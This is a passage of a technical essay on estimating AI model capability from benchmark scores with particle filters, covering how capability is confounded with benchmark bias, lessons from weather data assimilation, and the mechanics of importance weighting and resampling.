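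expected Δθ given Δz = Δz · q_θ / (q_θ + q_b)

variance of Δθ given Δz = q_θ − q_θ² / (q_θ + q_b) = q_θ · q_b / (q_θ + q_b)

The estimate assigns capability a fixed share of every movement, whatever caused it. The variance of capability does not depend on the scores. Steps in different months are independent, so the monthly variances add up to T · q_θ · q_b / (q_θ + q_b) after T months.

With q_θ = 0.04 and q_b = 0.01, the share is 80% and the variance grows by 0.008 a month. The standard deviation of the capability estimate is 0.31 logits after 12 months, 0.44 after 24 and 0.69 after 60. At 24 months, a 95% interval extends 0.86 logits either side of the estimate. If the estimate is 0, capabilities within the interval would produce unbiased scores from 46% to 74%.

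After 24 months, the scores reduce the standard deviation of capability from 0.98 to 0.44, but that of bias only from 0.49 to 0.44. Since the sum of capability and bias is known exactly, any error in the bias estimate appears in the capability estimate with the opposite sign.

A larger test makes almost no difference. The standard deviation after 24 months is 0.45 with 500 items a month and 0.44 with unlimited items. More particles do not help either, since they only bring the filter's answer closer to 0.44. If the starting bias is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the 24-month standard deviation rises to 0.53, and later scores do not remove the extra uncertainty.

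The result also depends heavily on the two variances. April's rise of one logit, again ignoring noise, implies a capability gain of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.09. An evaluator who believes that bias moves more than capability might swap the variances and infer a gain of 0.20 from the same score, with the same standard deviation. The two 95% intervals do not overlap, yet both models predict the same total variance of 0.05 a month and fit all future scores on the benchmark equally well. This also limits what an evaluator can learn about q_θ and q_b from the scores.

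The sum θ + b is much easier to track. With 500 items a month, its standard deviation settles at about 0.11 logits, so an evaluator can report it with some confidence, as long as readers don't mistake it for capability alone.

### Sudden changes

With normal steps, the tracker splits every movement in the same proportion. If capability and bias can also jump, it has to weigh two different stories about a large movement. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

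posterior odds = prior odds × P(scores | capability jumped) / P(scores | bias jumped)

Suppose the April rise comes entirely from a one-logit jump in either capability or bias. In both cases θ + b moves from 0 to 1, so the April score is equally probable and the likelihood ratio is 1. θ + b is also the same in both cases in May and every later month, so the posterior odds stay equal to the prior odds however many scores are collected.

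The prior odds have to come from a source other than the scores. Chauvin and colleagues found a rate of change that gives an endpoint a probability of about 0.07 of changing in a month. If every such change were a capability jump, which is a generous assumption, and bias jumped with the probability of 0.04 a month used earlier, the odds would be 1.8 to 1 in favour of capability, or a probability of 64%. A tracker that reports only the average estimate would then show a gain of 0.64 logits, even though the actual gain is either one logit or none.

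The size of a score jump can shift the odds between capability and bias, but only through prior beliefs about how large each kind of jump tends to be. If capability jumps have a standard deviation of 1 logit and bias jumps have a standard deviation of 0.5, a 1-logit jump is about four times as likely to come from capability as from bias. A 0.2-logit jump is roughly equally likely to come from either.

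Dates are more useful, because an evaluator who replaced the judge in April has good reason to suspect bias if scores shift that month. Dates help least with contamination, because it increases when a newly trained version arrives, and capability is likely to change in the same month.

Engineers who track objects with faulty sensors use similar jump models. *Variational-Based Nonlinear Bayesian Filtering with Biased Observations* (Chughtai, Majal and colleagues, 2021) describes a bias that appears suddenly in one of several sensors and then drifts. It reports that earlier particle filters for such biases used 15,000 to 20,000 particles. Using many particles helps the filter find rare jumps, but when capability can also jump, it doesn't help the evaluator tell a jump in capability from a jump in bias. With a single benchmark, the evaluator has no second benchmark for comparison.

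### Adding more benchmarks

Ten benchmarks provide such comparisons. Let each have its own bias, which moves independently with variance 0.01 a month, and let all of them measure the same capability. Again assume unlimited items and known starting biases. The inverse variances add, so with m benchmarks the variance of each month's capability step is

1 / (1/q_θ + m/q_b)

For ten benchmarks this is 1/(25 + 1,000), or just under 0.001. The standard deviation after 24 months falls from 0.44 to 0.15.

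That result assumes the biases are independent, but several causes of bias affect many benchmarks at once. One AI judge may grade them all, or one harness may run them all with the same token budget. A newer training set may contain material from every public benchmark. The last column of the table adds a shared drift with a variance of 0.005 a month, half that of each benchmark's own bias.

| Number of benchmarks | Standard deviation after 24 months, independent biases | Standard deviation after 24 months, with shared drift added |
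|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.33 |

When benchmarks share drift, the first ten provide most of the possible improvement, and the next ninety add almost nothing. An evaluator would gain more from a benchmark with a different judge, harness and source of questions than from more benchmarks of the same kind.

Even when the biases are independent, the scores alone cannot separate capability from bias. Ten scores depend on eleven unknowns, capability and the ten biases, and raising capability by h while lowering every bias by h leaves all the scores unchanged. Independence improves the estimate only because it makes all ten biases very unlikely to move by the same amount at the same time under the model.

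Test theorists have studied this problem as differential item functioning, in which an item is harder for one group of people than for another group of the same ability. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show that adding a constant to one group's ability and subtracting it from every item's shift leaves the answers unchanged. The data do determine how items shift relative to each other. If two items shift relative to each other, at least one has changed, but the analyst can't tell which. In the model used in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021), this common shift is the only thing left undetermined when there are at least three items and very large groups.

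In a numerical example from Wallin and Huang, five items have true shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the fifth item has not shifted would raise the estimate of the group's average ability by 0.8. The three unshifted items would then seem to have shifted by −0.8, and the statistical model would fit exactly as well as it does with the true shifts.

In the example, an analyst can also recover the right answer without knowing which items are sound, by finding the common shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts that remain. That common shift is the median, which is correctly 0 here. The method works because most of the items are sound. If the shifts were 0, 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the median would be 0.5 and the analyst would mistake half a logit of bias for ability.

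The estimate also depends on the distribution assumed for the steps. If five benchmarks shifted by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits in one month while capability stayed the same, the running model, with its normally distributed steps, would estimate a capability gain of 0.27 logits. It uses the average of the five shifts, so two biased benchmarks are enough to raise the estimate. A model with rare, large bias jumps would give an estimate closer to the median, which is 0 here. An evaluator who has the individual answers can also compare the items within a single benchmark. This would reveal a leak of twenty items, but not a new judge that is more lenient on every item.

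*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) applies a comparison of this kind to real models. It predicts each model's score on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, from its score on an older benchmark, MATH-500, with both on the logit scale. It then tests whether models released after AIME 2025 score higher than predicted, as they would if they had trained on its problems. With 90 models, the estimated shift was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so modest contamination remains possible. Every model in the comparison was newer than MATH-500, so any of them could have trained on it. If newer models had inflated scores on both benchmarks, much of the inflation could cancel out.

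These comparisons also work only if the benchmarks measure the same thing. If a model improves only at mathematics, its mathematics scores will rise relative to its other scores, just as they would if the mathematics benchmark had leaked.

### Assumptions that separate the two

#### A curved response

The response curve is nonlinear, and in some systems nonlinearity makes a sensor's bias observable. *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries* (2015) examines estimating a battery's charge from sensors that may be biased. Charge and bias can both be recovered only because voltage is a nonlinear function of charge. If the function were linear, as in a capacitor, the system would be unobservable.

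This does not carry over to the tracker. In the battery, the sensor's bias is added after the curve has turned charge into voltage. In the running model, bias is added to capability before the curve is applied, so the curve bends both in the same way. Some contamination does act after the curve. For example, a model that has memorised 5% of the answers gets those items right whatever its capability. Even then, the evaluator would need to know how far capability had moved between tests to use the curvature. Measuring the current shows how far a battery's charge has moved, but no comparable measurement exists for a frontier model.

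#### Bias that fades

Suppose instead that bias tends to return to zero, keeping a fraction φ of its value each month before the next random step. The rows in the observability check become (1, 1) and (1, φ), which are linearly independent whenever φ is not 1. Capability and bias are then identifiable if the evaluator knows φ.

With φ = 0.9 and the same step variances, the standard deviation of capability no longer grows without limit. It settles at about 0.22 logits, half the earlier figure for 24 months. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the assumption that bias fades. A bias that fades at this rate has a long-run standard deviation of 0.23 logits even without any test scores, and perfect scores lower that only to 0.22.

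The assumption that bias fades may well be false, since contamination can persist. If bias is really a random walk, a tracker with φ set to 0.9 would still report a standard deviation of 0.22 after 24 months, while the standard deviation of its actual errors would be about 0.47.

#### Smooth capability

An evaluator could also assume that capability grows smoothly, so that any irregular movement must be bias. Suppose capability grows at a known rate, plus random monthly steps with a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.2. The standard deviation of capability after 24 months drops to 0.10, but the tracker now attributes 96% of any unexpected movement to bias. If a new version gained one logit more than expected, the capability estimate would rise by only 0.04 logits more than expected. Providers replace models abruptly, so this is a poor assumption for a model served under a fixed name,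 though it may be more reasonable for an average over many developers.

Growth that slows as ability rises, as in the reading model of Wang and colleagues, helps in a similar way. If a frontier model's capability followed a known law of this kind, its growth rate would be some evidence of its true level. Nobody has established such a law for frontier models, and a slowdown caused by the law would be hard to distinguish from one caused by a ceiling.

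#### Small or one-sided bias

Nóvoa, Racca and Magri (2023) point out in *Inferring unknown unknowns* that existing filters for biased models do not guarantee a unique estimate of the bias and can produce unrealistically large ones. They penalise large biases, which makes the estimate unique but not necessarily correct. On a single benchmark, a penalty on bias alone would set the bias to zero and attribute every change in score to capability.

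A weaker assumption concerns only the sign of the bias. If the bias starts at zero, contamination is its only source, and contamination never lowers a score, then b cannot be negative and capability cannot exceed θ + b. This gives the evaluator an upper limit on capability without assuming the size of the bias. The limit fails once a stricter judge or a tight token budget can lower scores.

### The same problem in weather forecasting

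Weather forecasters have dealt with this problem for decades. Several times a day, a forecasting centre estimates the current state of the atmosphere by combining its latest forecast with new observations, a procedure called data assimilation. The result, called the analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast. Both the forecasting model and the instruments have biases. Dee notes in *Bias and data assimilation* that the biases of satellite instruments are often larger than the useful signal.

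In the simplest case, where both measure the same quantity, the average difference between observation and forecast is

average difference = observation bias − model bias

When a benchmark score is higher than predicted, the prediction of capability may have been too low, or the benchmark may now overstate capability. The same ambiguity arises when a satellite instrument reads one degree warmer than the forecast on average, because the instrument may read too warm or the forecast may be too cold. According to Dee, no general method can identify the source from this difference alone.

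The mathematics goes back to *Treatment of Bias in Recursive Filtering* (Friedland, 1969), which studies a linear system with a constant unknown bias in its dynamics, its measurements or both. It shows that a filter can first estimate the state as if there were no bias, then estimate the bias from the leftover errors, and finally correct the state. If capability follows a random walk and the benchmark bias is constant, the last step subtracts one logit from the capability estimate for every logit of estimated bias. But the second step fails because a constant bias cancels out of the month-to-month changes in score and so does not affect the errors. *Recursive Filtering in the Presence of Biases with Irreducible Uncertainty* (Friedland, 1976) simplifies the method for cases where filtering cannot reduce the uncertainty about the bias, and uses a biased sensor as an example.

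*Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (Bach, 2026) proves a general version of the limit. If the dynamics are linear and a constant shift of the state leaves every observation unchanged, no method that uses only the observations can detect the corresponding bias. The proof covers filters that treat bias as part of the state, as the tracker does, and methods that maximise the likelihood. The prior on the starting state can favour one estimate of the bias, but its contribution does not grow with more observations.

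He also tested this on a small system with four state variables and two observations. After each run he corrected the forecasting model by its average error, as seen through the observations, and ran it again. By the third correction, the part of the bias that affected the observations had fallen to the level of sampling noise. The total bias stopped falling at about 0.39, close to the 0.38 that the theory predicts.

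#### Telling a bad instrument from a bad model

Dee reproduces a plot, from work by Haimberger, of the average difference between temperature forecasts and weather-balloon measurements in the stratosphere over several decades. The curve moves in three periods, but different causes can look alike on the plot, and it took other evidence to identify them. A jump of about one degree in 1975 and 1976 came from a faulty correction to satellite data, which had distorted the forecasts. A rise in the late 1980s came from new balloon equipment in Australia and the Pacific. A trend in the 1990s again came from the forecasting system, which produced too much tropical rain as it took in more humidity data.

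To correct the balloon records, Haimberger assumed that forecast errors are global and station errors are local. This is similar to the independence assumption for ten benchmarks, under which a change common to all of them counts as capability and a change in only one counts as bias. Haimberger's assumption has the same weakness, since a fault shared by all the stations would look like a forecast error.

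Dee warns that attributing bias to the wrong source forces the analysis to agree with the biased source, and that ignoring a known bias may be the safest option when its source is uncertain. For an evaluator, the equivalent would be to report θ + b without separating the two. When the attribution is right, the benefit is large. In a simulated example with unbiased observations, correcting the model reduced the average error from 0.21 to 0.02 in a period with few observations, and from 0.11 to 0.02 in a period with many. Without the correction, the change in observing frequency alone would have looked like a change in climate.

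#### When the correction imports the error

*The effect of NWP model bias on radiance bias correction schemes* (Eyre, 2017) shows that when forecasters correct instruments by comparing them with a biased weather model, the corrections pull the analysis towards the model's own bias. Eyre studied a system with a single variable, in which some observations are unbiased and others need correction. With weights chosen to resemble the British Met Office's global system, about 30% of the model's bias remained in the forecasts and analyses.

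In one of his formulas, the fraction of the model's bias that remains depends on the weight of the unbiased observations. It is 0.27 when that weight is 0.2, 0.45 when it is 0.1, and 1 when it is zero. Without unbiased observations, then, the analysis keeps all of the model's bias, even though the corrected instruments seem to agree with it perfectly. An evaluator who expects capability to follow a trend, and recalibrates the benchmark whenever scores depart from it, would get the same kind of agreement, and the capability estimate would follow the trend even if the true capability did not.

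Forecasters have tried to solve this problem by adding other data. Tamang, Ebtehaj and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Variational Data Assimilation for Bias Treatment using the Wasserstein Metric*, pull the analysis towards a reference dataset that is noisier than the model and the observations but less biased. Fowler, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of the timing of anchor observations*, give a two-variable example that matches the tracker almost exactly. In it, a biased observation contributes the row (1, 1), as a benchmark score does, and an unbiased one contributes the row (1, 0), which raises the rank to two.

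## How sequential importance sampling weights possible histories

Each simulated history in a particle filter is called a particle. It has a value for capability and for every kind of bias in each month so far, and a weight, which is its share of the evaluator's belief. Sequential importance sampling is the rule for updating the weights. Unattributed numbers below are calculated from invented values, as before.

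### The algorithm

Let x_t be a particle's state in month t, meaning its capability and all its bias terms. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Draw N starting states from the prior and give each a weight of 1/N.
2. When a score k_t arrives, extend each history by drawing a new state x_t from a proposal, a distribution that the evaluator is free to choose.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the likelihood of the score and the transition density of the step, and divide by the proposal density.
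4. Divide every weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Read off the estimates. The capability estimate is the weighted average of θ, and the probability that capability exceeds some threshold is the total weight of the particles above it.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat with every new score. In symbols, step 3 is

W_t = w_(t−1) · L(k_t | x_t) · f(x_t | x_(t−1)) / r(x_t | x_(t−1), k_t)

Here w_(t−1) is the old weight and W_t is the new one before step 4. L is the probability of the score given the new state, f is the model's density for the step from the old state to the new one, and r is the proposal's density for that step. Doucet, Godsill and Andrieu (2000) give this general form in *On sequential Monte Carlo sampling methods for Bayesian filtering* and show that many earlier algorithms are special cases of it.

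Updating a particle's weight doesn't require going back to old scores. The posterior density of a whole history is proportional to the density of its starting state times every f and L so far. The algorithm generated that history with a density equal to the starting density times every r so far. The weight is the ratio of the first density to the second, so each month the algorithm multiplies it by the new f times the new L, divided by the new r.

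In practice, a program stores the logarithms of the weights, which *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2019) recommends for numerical stability. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 500 items correctly, any particular pattern of 300 right and 200 wrong answers has a probability of about 10^(−146). The product of three such monthly probabilities is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, which would round it to zero.

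### Why the division works

Suppose the model gives a scoring jump a 4% probability in any month, but the evaluator wants to examine jumps more closely and draws them for half of 1,000 particles. Each of the 500 particles that jump has its weight multiplied by 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, and each of the other 500 has its weight multiplied by 0.96/0.5 = 1.92. The jumping particles then have a total weight of 40 out of 1,000, which matches the model's 4%, so the evaluator gets more examples of jumps without making jumps more probable.

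The same cancellation works for any quantity h and any proposal:

sum of r · (f / r) · h = sum of f · h

The left side is the average of h over draws from the proposal, with each value of h multiplied by f/r, and the right side is the average of h under the model. For continuous states, integrals replace the sums. Dividing by the total weight introduces a small error when the number of particles is finite, which vanishes as the number grows.

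The proposal must be able to generate every step that the model allows. If it never draws a jump, weighting cannot recover the histories that contain one. The proposal should also have heavier tails than its target. Naesseth and colleagues warn that the weights can otherwise have infinite variance. Suppose an evaluator draws capability steps with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the model's standard deviation is 0.2. A step of 0.4 logits is then very rare among the particles, but its factor f/r is about 200, so a single draw of that size can dominate the estimate.

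### The bootstrap filter

The simplest proposal is the model's own transition: each particle takes a random step of the kind that the running model prescribes, without regard to the new score. Then r equals f, the two cancel, and only the likelihood remains:

W_t = w_(t−1) · L(k_t | x_t)

This carries out the usual Bayesian update on a sample of histories.

Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993), in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*, introduced the bootstrap filter, which combines this update with resampling, copying high-weight particles and dropping low-weight ones. In one of their tests, the measurement depended on the square of the hidden state, so a positive and a negative value could explain it equally well. The extended Kalman filter, which replaces curves with straight lines and describes belief with a single normal distribution, put the true state inside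 its 95% region only about 30% of the time. The bootstrap filter, with 500 samples, stayed close to the true state for most of the run. At one step its estimate had two separate peaks, and the true state lay near the larger one. A capability tracker also needs to keep rival explanations.

Cappé, Godsill and Moulines note that many regard the 1993 paper as the start of modern sequential Monte Carlo, but its ingredients are older. Handschin and Mayne used importance sampling with the transition as the proposal in 1969, and Doucet and colleagues suggest that computers were then too slow for such methods to spread. Johansen (2023) writes in *The Bootstrap (Particle) Filter* that a 1992 paper by Stewart and McCarty contains essentially the same idea as the bootstrap filter without spelling out the algorithm, and that Pierre Del Moral and co-authors wrote related technical reports in 1992 and 1993.

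### One update by hand

Five particles are enough to show an update, though far too few for real use. A model gets 62 of 100 items right on a benchmark with slope 1, difficulty 0, floor 0 and ceiling 1. Each particle has already taken this month's random step and had a weight of 20% before the score arrived.

| Capability θ | Bias b | Expected score | Probability of exactly 62 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
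| −0.5 | 0 | 37.8% | 0.00005% | 0.0003% |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.45% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 62.2% | 8.2% | 47.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 8.2% | 47.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 0.44% | 2.6% |

The new weights are the probabilities in the fourth column divided by their total, 17.3%. The third and fourth particles get the same weight because θ + b is 0.5 for both, although one has higher capability and the other has higher bias.

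The weighted averages are 0.26 for capability and 0.24 for bias. Their sum has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.11, while capability alone has a standard deviation of 0.27. As with a jump of unknown origin, the average for capability matches neither of the two main explanations.

The effective sample size is a rough count of the particles that still have substantial weight. It equals one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It would be 5 if the weights were equal, but here it is 1/0.451, or about 2.2.

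### What the particles can represent

Gordon and colleagues require only that the evaluator be able to draw starting states, draw the random steps, and calculate the likelihood. The binomial distribution therefore needs no normal approximation, and the bootstrap filter needs no formula for the transition density. Kantas, Doucet and colleagues (2015) point out in *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models* that the bootstrap filter is the only version that can run for some complex models, because their steps are easy to simulate but the density of those steps is impossible to compute.

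A cloud of particles can represent the lopsided shape that a benchmark's ceiling can produce, which a normal distribution cannot. Suppose a model gets 470 of 500 items right on a benchmark with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%. Among whole-number values of θ + b, 4 makes this score most probable. Compared with its probability at 4, the score is 0.90 times as probable at 5, 0.74 times at 6, and 0.63 times if capability is unlimited. It is only 0.15 times as probable at 3, and less than a millionth as probable at 2. The score therefore sets a fairly firm lower limit on θ + b but almost no upper limit.

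The bias terms from the revised model are just as easy to include, because each particle draws its own contamination growth and scoring jumps. If several benchmark scores arrive in the same month, their joint likelihood is the product of their separate likelihoods, provided their random errors are independent.

Tests need not come at regular intervals either. Fearnhead and Künsch (2017) note in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* that the method extends easily to unequally spaced observations. If six weeks pass between tests instead of a month, the variance of the capability step rises from 0.04 to 0.06, and the probability of at least one scoring jump rises from 4% to 5.9%.

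When a result is missing, the evaluator lets the particles take their random steps and leaves the weights unchanged. Tulsyan, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *On-line Bayesian parameter estimation in general non-linear state-space models*, tested this on a simulated system with five unknown constants. With half the measurements missing, the estimates stayed near the true values, but their standard deviations rose by 32% to 140%. The method assumes that results go missing at random. A company that publishes only its good scores violates this assumption, and the tracker would then overestimate capability unless the likelihood included the chance that a score is published.

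### A running estimate of how well each model fits

Dividing the total from step 4 by the number of particles gives the estimated probability of the new score under the model, given all earlier scores. In the five-particle example, this is 17.3% divided by 5, or about 3.5%. Multiplying these monthly estimates together gives the model's evidence, which is the estimated probability of the entire record.

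Fearnhead and Künsch note that this product is correct on average, though the individual monthly factors generally are not. The estimate still varies from run to run. Kantas and colleagues report that its relative variance grows exponentially with the number of months under plain importance sampling. They also report that, under suitable conditions, resampling can keep that growth proportional to the number of months divided by the number of particles.

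An evaluator can use the evidence to compare two versions of the tracker, one with the earlier jump rule for scoring bias and one with the running model's normal steps. If θ + b was exactly 0 in March, April's 381 correct answers out of 500 are about six times as probable under the jump rule, so that one month multiplies the odds in favor of the jump rule by about six.

However, the evidence cannot show whether capability or bias jumped, because a third version, in which capability makes those jumps and the bias stays constant, would have exactly the same evidence as the version with scoring jumps.

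### Putting a scoring jump into the proposal

If the evaluator announced a new judge for April, the revised model already sets J_t to 1 in that month, so every particle draws a jump with standard deviation τ. The weights need no correction because the proposal is still the same as the transition.

An unannounced jump is harder to detect. Of 1,000 bootstrap particles, only about 40 jump in a given month, and only about two of those would land within 0.2 logits of the value that fits April's score. Drawing jumps for half of the particles, and correcting the weights by the factors of 0.08 and 1.92 from the earlier example, raises that number to about 28. The drawback is that in a month without a jump, half of the particles carry very little weight.

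The table shows both sides of this trade-off, giving the approximate effective sample size after the update. All 1,000 particles start at θ + b = 0, capability takes its usual steps, and τ is 0.5. A month without change would produce a score of 300 on average.

| Proposal | Score of 300 | Score of 381 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of particles jump (bootstrap) | 680 | 3 |
| Half of the particles jump, weights corrected | 360 | 30 |
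| Announced date, so all particles jump | 320 | 70 |
| Step chosen in the light of the score | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the bootstrap proposal, the estimate after the April rise depends on about three particles. Gordon and colleagues described this weakness in 1993, noting that most samples contribute little to the estimate when the likelihood is large only where the prior has few samples.

### Looking at the score first

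The last row of the table uses what Doucet and colleagues call the optimal importance function, which draws the new state from its distribution given both the old state and the new score. If only the scoring can jump, a particle at θ + b = 0 then has about a 95% chance of drawing a scoring jump after a score of 381 and a 2% chance after a score of 300.

With this proposal the weight formula simplifies to

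W_t = w_(t−1) · P(k_t | x_(t−1))

The second factor is the probability of the score given the old state, averaged over all the steps the particle might take. It does not depend on the step drawn, so the weight does not vary randomly for a given history and score. The effective sample size reaches 1,000 here only because all the particles start from the same total. Particles with different starting totals would have unequal weights.

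For the running model this average has no simple formula, but the score depends only on θ + b, so a computer can find the average by numerical integration over a single variable. It then draws the total change and divides it between capability and bias according to the model. Doucet and colleagues describe an approximation that needs less computation. It finds the most probable new state and draws from a normal distribution around it, and the weight formula corrects for the approximation error. Their method covers binomial counts with a plain logistic curve, but a floor or ceiling changes the curve from the form they assume. A single normal distribution is also a poor match when the state may either jump or stay put.

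A better proposal helps more when the scores are surprising. Doucet and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 500 steps each, resampling whenever the effective sample size fell below a third of the particles. In a linear model with 500 particles, the optimal proposal cut the share of steps that needed resampling from 20% to 8%, but the average error barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.79. In a strongly nonlinear model, an approximation to the optimal proposal cut the share from 17.7% to 6.5% and the error from 5.59 to 5.23. In both tests, the simulated data followed the filter's own model, with no jumps. In ordinary months, then, an evaluator loses little by using the bootstrap proposal.

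#### The auxiliary particle filter

Pitt and Shephard, in *Filtering via Simulation*, argue that the basic particle filter is not robust to outliers. Their auxiliary particle filter uses the new score to choose which histories to extend. A common version, set out in *Learning to Bias* (2026), works in two stages. It first predicts where each particle will be if its next step equals the average step, and calculates the likelihood of the score at that point, m. It then picks histories to extend with probabilities proportional to

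w_(t−1) · L(k_t | m)

Each chosen history takes a random step as usual and receives the weight

W_t = L(k_t | x_t) / L(k_t | m)

The division removes the advantage that the history gained in the first stage.

Suppose two equally weighted particles have θ + b at 0 and 0.5, and the score is 62 out of 100, as in the earlier example. The average step is zero, so m is each particle's present position. The likelihoods of the score are 0.45% and 8.2%, so about 95% of the new particles will descend from the second particle. If one of these moves to 0.6, its weight is 0.87. If a rare descendant of the first particle moves to 0.4, it fits the score about equally well, but its weight is 16.7 because the first stage gave its ancestor little chance of being selected. A few such particles can make the estimate erratic.

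Looking ahead, as the auxiliary particle filter does, does not always help. Johansen and Doucet show in *A Note on Auxiliary Particle Filters* that, contrary to popular belief, the filter's estimates do not always have lower variance than those of ordinary filters with resampling. Tulsyan and colleagues chose a simpler filter for their method because the auxiliary filter needs more computation and can perform poorly when the hidden state takes large random steps.

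The common version also handles unannounced scoring jumps poorly, because the average jump is zero and the predicted point m therefore leaves the jump out. If all 1,000 particles start at the same total, the first stage treats them alike and the second draws their steps without regard to the score, so the effective sample size in April is again about three.

The remedy is to use the score in both stages. Kantas and colleagues describe a general form of the filter in which the first stage uses the full average P(k_t | x_(t−1)) and the second draws from the optimal proposal. This approach, called full adaptation, makes the weights nearly constant. *On the auxiliary particle filter* (2007) derives the first-stage weights that minimise the error and finds, in one example, that they come close to full adaptation when observations are very precise compared with the random steps. That result applies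 only loosely here because, with 500 items, the measurement error near the middle of the running model's curve is about half a typical monthly step in θ + b.

An evaluator who receives one score a month can also take the cruder approach of using more particles. The computation for a bootstrap update grows only in proportion to the number of particles, and a million particles would leave about 3,000 effective ones after April's score.

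## How particle degeneracy limits the tracker

After a surprising score such as April's, a few particles can end up with nearly all the weight, which is called weight degeneracy. The usual remedy is resampling, but it causes path degeneracy, the loss of distinct early histories as particles come to share ancestors. This matters especially for a capability tracker because it can make the filter's estimate of the measurement bias look precise when the scores contain no information about that bias. As before, numbers without a named source are calculated from the illustrative values.

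### Why the weights concentrate

Without resampling, a bootstrap particle's weight is the product of its monthly likelihoods, so differences in weight between particles compound from month to month. The loss factor, which is the number of particles divided by the effective sample size, summarizes these differences. It equals one plus the relative variance of the weights (their variance divided by their squared mean).

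Suppose that each month's test has 500 items and measures θ + b with a variance of 0.008, as on the plain logistic curve at 50%. Between tests, θ + b takes a random step with variance 0.05. If the scores never move, the loss factor grows about 2.1-fold a month. A million particles then shrink to about 120 effective ones after 12 months, and after 24 months a single particle holds nearly all the weight. Real scores fluctuate, and with fluctuations of the size the model predicts, the factor typically grows 3.3-fold a month, leaving about one effective particle out of the million within a year.

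Adding more particles therefore won't work in the long run, since each extra month requires about three times as many. In *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems*, Koskela, Johansen and colleagues (2019) note that never resampling usually causes the same exponential growth in variance.

### Collapse in a single month

The weights can also collapse in one update. Let the particles' values of θ + b follow a normal distribution with variance P before the score arrives, let the score measure θ + b with noise variance R, and let y be the surprise, the distance in logits between the result and the particles' average. The loss factor is the average squared likelihood divided by the square of the average likelihood. For normal distributions this works out, with many particles, as

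N / ESS = (P + R) / √(R(2P + R)) · exp( y²P / ((P + R)(2P + R)) )

where N is the number of particles and ESS the effective sample size. The first part is the cost of learning anything from the score, and the exponential is the cost of being surprised by it. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) expresses the same ratio as one plus the chi-square divergence, a measure of how far the posterior lies from the prior. *Importance Sampling* (2015) likewise finds that this quantity governs the computational cost when the particles come from the prior.

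The table sets P to 0.05, the variance of one month's steps, as if the previous score had fixed θ + b exactly.

| Items in the test | Loss factor, no surprise | Surprise of half a logit | Surprise of one logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 64 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 15 | 5,800 |
| 5,000 | 5.7 | 65 | 98,000 |

In an ordinary month, a 500-item test cuts the effective number of particles by about half. If a new judge or token budget shifts the result by one logit and the filter allows only normal steps, that number falls to about one for every 5,800 particles. The running model's benchmark is less informative than the table assumes because it has a guessing floor and a ceiling. For April's 381 correct answers, an exact calculation shows that the effective number falls by a factor of about 800.

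The table also shows that the filter performs worse when the test is more precise. The likelihood is narrower, so fewer particles land where it is high. When R is very small, the first part of the formula is close to √(P/2R), so a hundredfold increase in items raises the loss about tenfold. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* reports simulations with five unknowns and five measurements, in which one weight comes to dominate even if the number of particles grows as the fourth power of the measurements' precision (one divided by the noise's standard deviation). Every added item still improves the exact posterior, and only the approximation gets worse, so an evaluator who sees a low effective sample size should change the algorithm and keep the large test.

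The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates the problem by using draws from a standard normal distribution to sample a target distribution that lies entirely above 5. Only about three draws in ten million are useful, because the rest fall below 5. A one-logit change in score poses a similar problem, since it lies 4.5 standard deviations from the centre of the random steps for a single month.

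### Resampling

Resampling replaces the weighted particles with N copies of equal weight. In the simplest version, multinomial resampling, the program draws N particles with replacement, picking each with probability equal to its weight. High-weight particles get several copies, most low-weight ones get none, and the copies separate again at their next random step.

Resampling can also eliminate a good explanation by chance. In the earlier example with five particles, two of them each held 47.4% of the weight. One explained the score by higher capability and the other by bias. The probability that multinomial resampling makes no copies of a given one of these two is 0.526⁵, or 4%, so one of two equally good explanations disappears in 8% of runs.

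Systematic resampling avoids this. The program lays the particles end to end on a line of length N, giving each a stretch equal to N times its weight. It then marks points one unit apart, starting from a random offset, and copies the particle at each point. The two leading particles in the example each cover 2.37 units, so each gets two or three copies.

Fearnhead and Künsch point out that resampling always increases the error of the current estimate. The benefit comes only later, when copies of the same particle follow different paths. An evaluator should therefore calculate the month's capability estimate before resampling.

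For the same reason, many filters resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as half the particles. With 500 items and the running model's response curve, a single update from equal weights pushes the effective sample size below that threshold in about half of ordinary months. A lower threshold preserves more early history but leaves the weights more uneven when the next surprising result arrives.

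### The loss of ancestors

Each round of resampling leaves some particles without descendants. If all weights are equal and resampling is multinomial, about 37% of the particles leave no copies in the first round, and after 24 rounds only about 7% of the original particles still have descendants. Kantas and colleagues note that, for any fixed early month, all surviving histories eventually pass through a single particle. They call this a fundamental weakness because no fixed number of particles can represent a whole history accurately once the history is long enough.

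The speed of this process depends on the effective sample size. Under multinomial resampling, two randomly chosen particles share a parent with probability

sum of squared weights = 1 / ESS

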